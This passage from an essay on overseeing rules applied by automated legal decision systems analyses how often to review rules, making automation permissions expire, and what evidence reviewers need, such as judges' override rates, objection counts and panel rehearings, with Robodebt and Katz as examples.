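More frequent review leaves reviewers less time for each rule, even though it seems safer. In a hypothetical system with 3,000 rules and ten reviewers who each work 200 days a year, reviewing every rule annually would leave two-thirds of a day per rule, while a ten-year cycle would leave almost seven days.

If T is the interval in years, a rule that goes out of date at a random moment waits T/2 years on average for its next review. If each review catches an outdated rule with probability p, the expected total wait is

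T/2 + T(1 − p)/p.

The second term counts the extra intervals lost when reviewers miss the problem.

| Interval | Days per rule | Assumed chance of catching the problem | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7 | 10% | 9.5 years |
| 3 years | 2 | 50% | 4.5 years |
| 5 years | 3.3 | 80% | 3.8 years |
| 10 years | 6.7 | 90% | 6.1 years |

The annual review does worst because reviewers have time to do little more than sign. The percentages are guesses, and the formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the problem. If the same people overlook the same thing each time, the problem will take longer to catch. AI could prepare the evidence and make shorter intervals workable, though somebody would still have to read it and decide.

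A fixed interval also treats a rule applied to 40 claims a year the same as one applied to 40,000. A long maximum, perhaps ten years, would make more sense, with an earlier review if objections to a rule double or human judges begin to disagree about it. The long maximum would answer part of Madison's complaint, because businesses and claimants could plan around most rules for several years.

### What should expire

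When a rule expires, the result favours one side. Motorists gain if the rule that allows parking charges lapses, and the government saves money by doing nothing if a rule that entitles people to a benefit lapses. In the United States, an official who repeals a regulation normally has to explain the decision and defend it in court, but letting the regulation lapse may avoid much of that.

A legislature could put an expiry date on the permission to automate a rule, rather than on the rule itself. For example, it could allow a system to decide parking claims under *Beavis* for five years. If nobody renewed the permission, *Beavis* would still be the law and human judges would hear the claims, so neither side would win by default.

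Delay would still help some parties, such as debtors and a government that owes benefits. Handing judges 100,000 claims on one day would also put so much pressure on the reviewers that they might approve anything. A gradual handover would be easier to manage. Human judges could take 5% of the claims in the first month after a missed deadline, 10% in the second, and so on until the review is finished. The late reviewers could also read the judges' decisions.

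### What reviewers need to see

The energy agencies asked the public for comments, which mostly come from people who already know that a rule exists. An automated system can provide better evidence if someone other than its operator decides what it must record.

| Evidence | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Human overrides | Judges reject the machine's answer more often under one rule | New judges, or harder cases |
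| Objections sorted by legal ground | One ground becomes much more common | A website has published a template |
| Novelty flags | Many flagged files raise the same question | The claim form has changed |
| Files that human panels decide again | The panels and the machine disagree | Judges also disagree with each other |

A low override rate may mean that the machine is right or that judges have stopped checking its answers. Reviewers should therefore see how long judges spent on each file, and how the override rate differs between judges who saw the machine's answer first and those who did not.

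Panels of judges can separately check machine-applied rules by deciding old files again. If a panel rehears 400 random files and disagrees with the machine in 8% of them, the true rate of disagreement is probably between about 5% and 11%. A second panel should decide the same files, because two groups of judges might disagree with each other just as often. The files should also come from one rule or a small group of rules, because a sample drawn from all the rules would hide a problem with a single one.

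The operator shouldn't choose which figures the reviewers see. In Robodebt, tribunal members either questioned or accepted income averaging in about 545 decisions, and questioned it in about 79% of them. An independent reviewer who saw that figure would have had to ask why the scheme was still running.

Panels should also answer two questions about each file: what the current law requires, and whether the result is acceptable. If judges in 1966 had been asked only the first question about Katz's recordings, most would have said that *Goldman* allowed them, and the machine would have scored well. If a panel agrees with the machine on the law in 98% of files but finds the result unacceptable in 30%, the software is applying the law correctly but the rule may be flawed. The reviewers should then send the rule to a court or legislature that can change it, because renewing or replacing the software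 would not change the rule.
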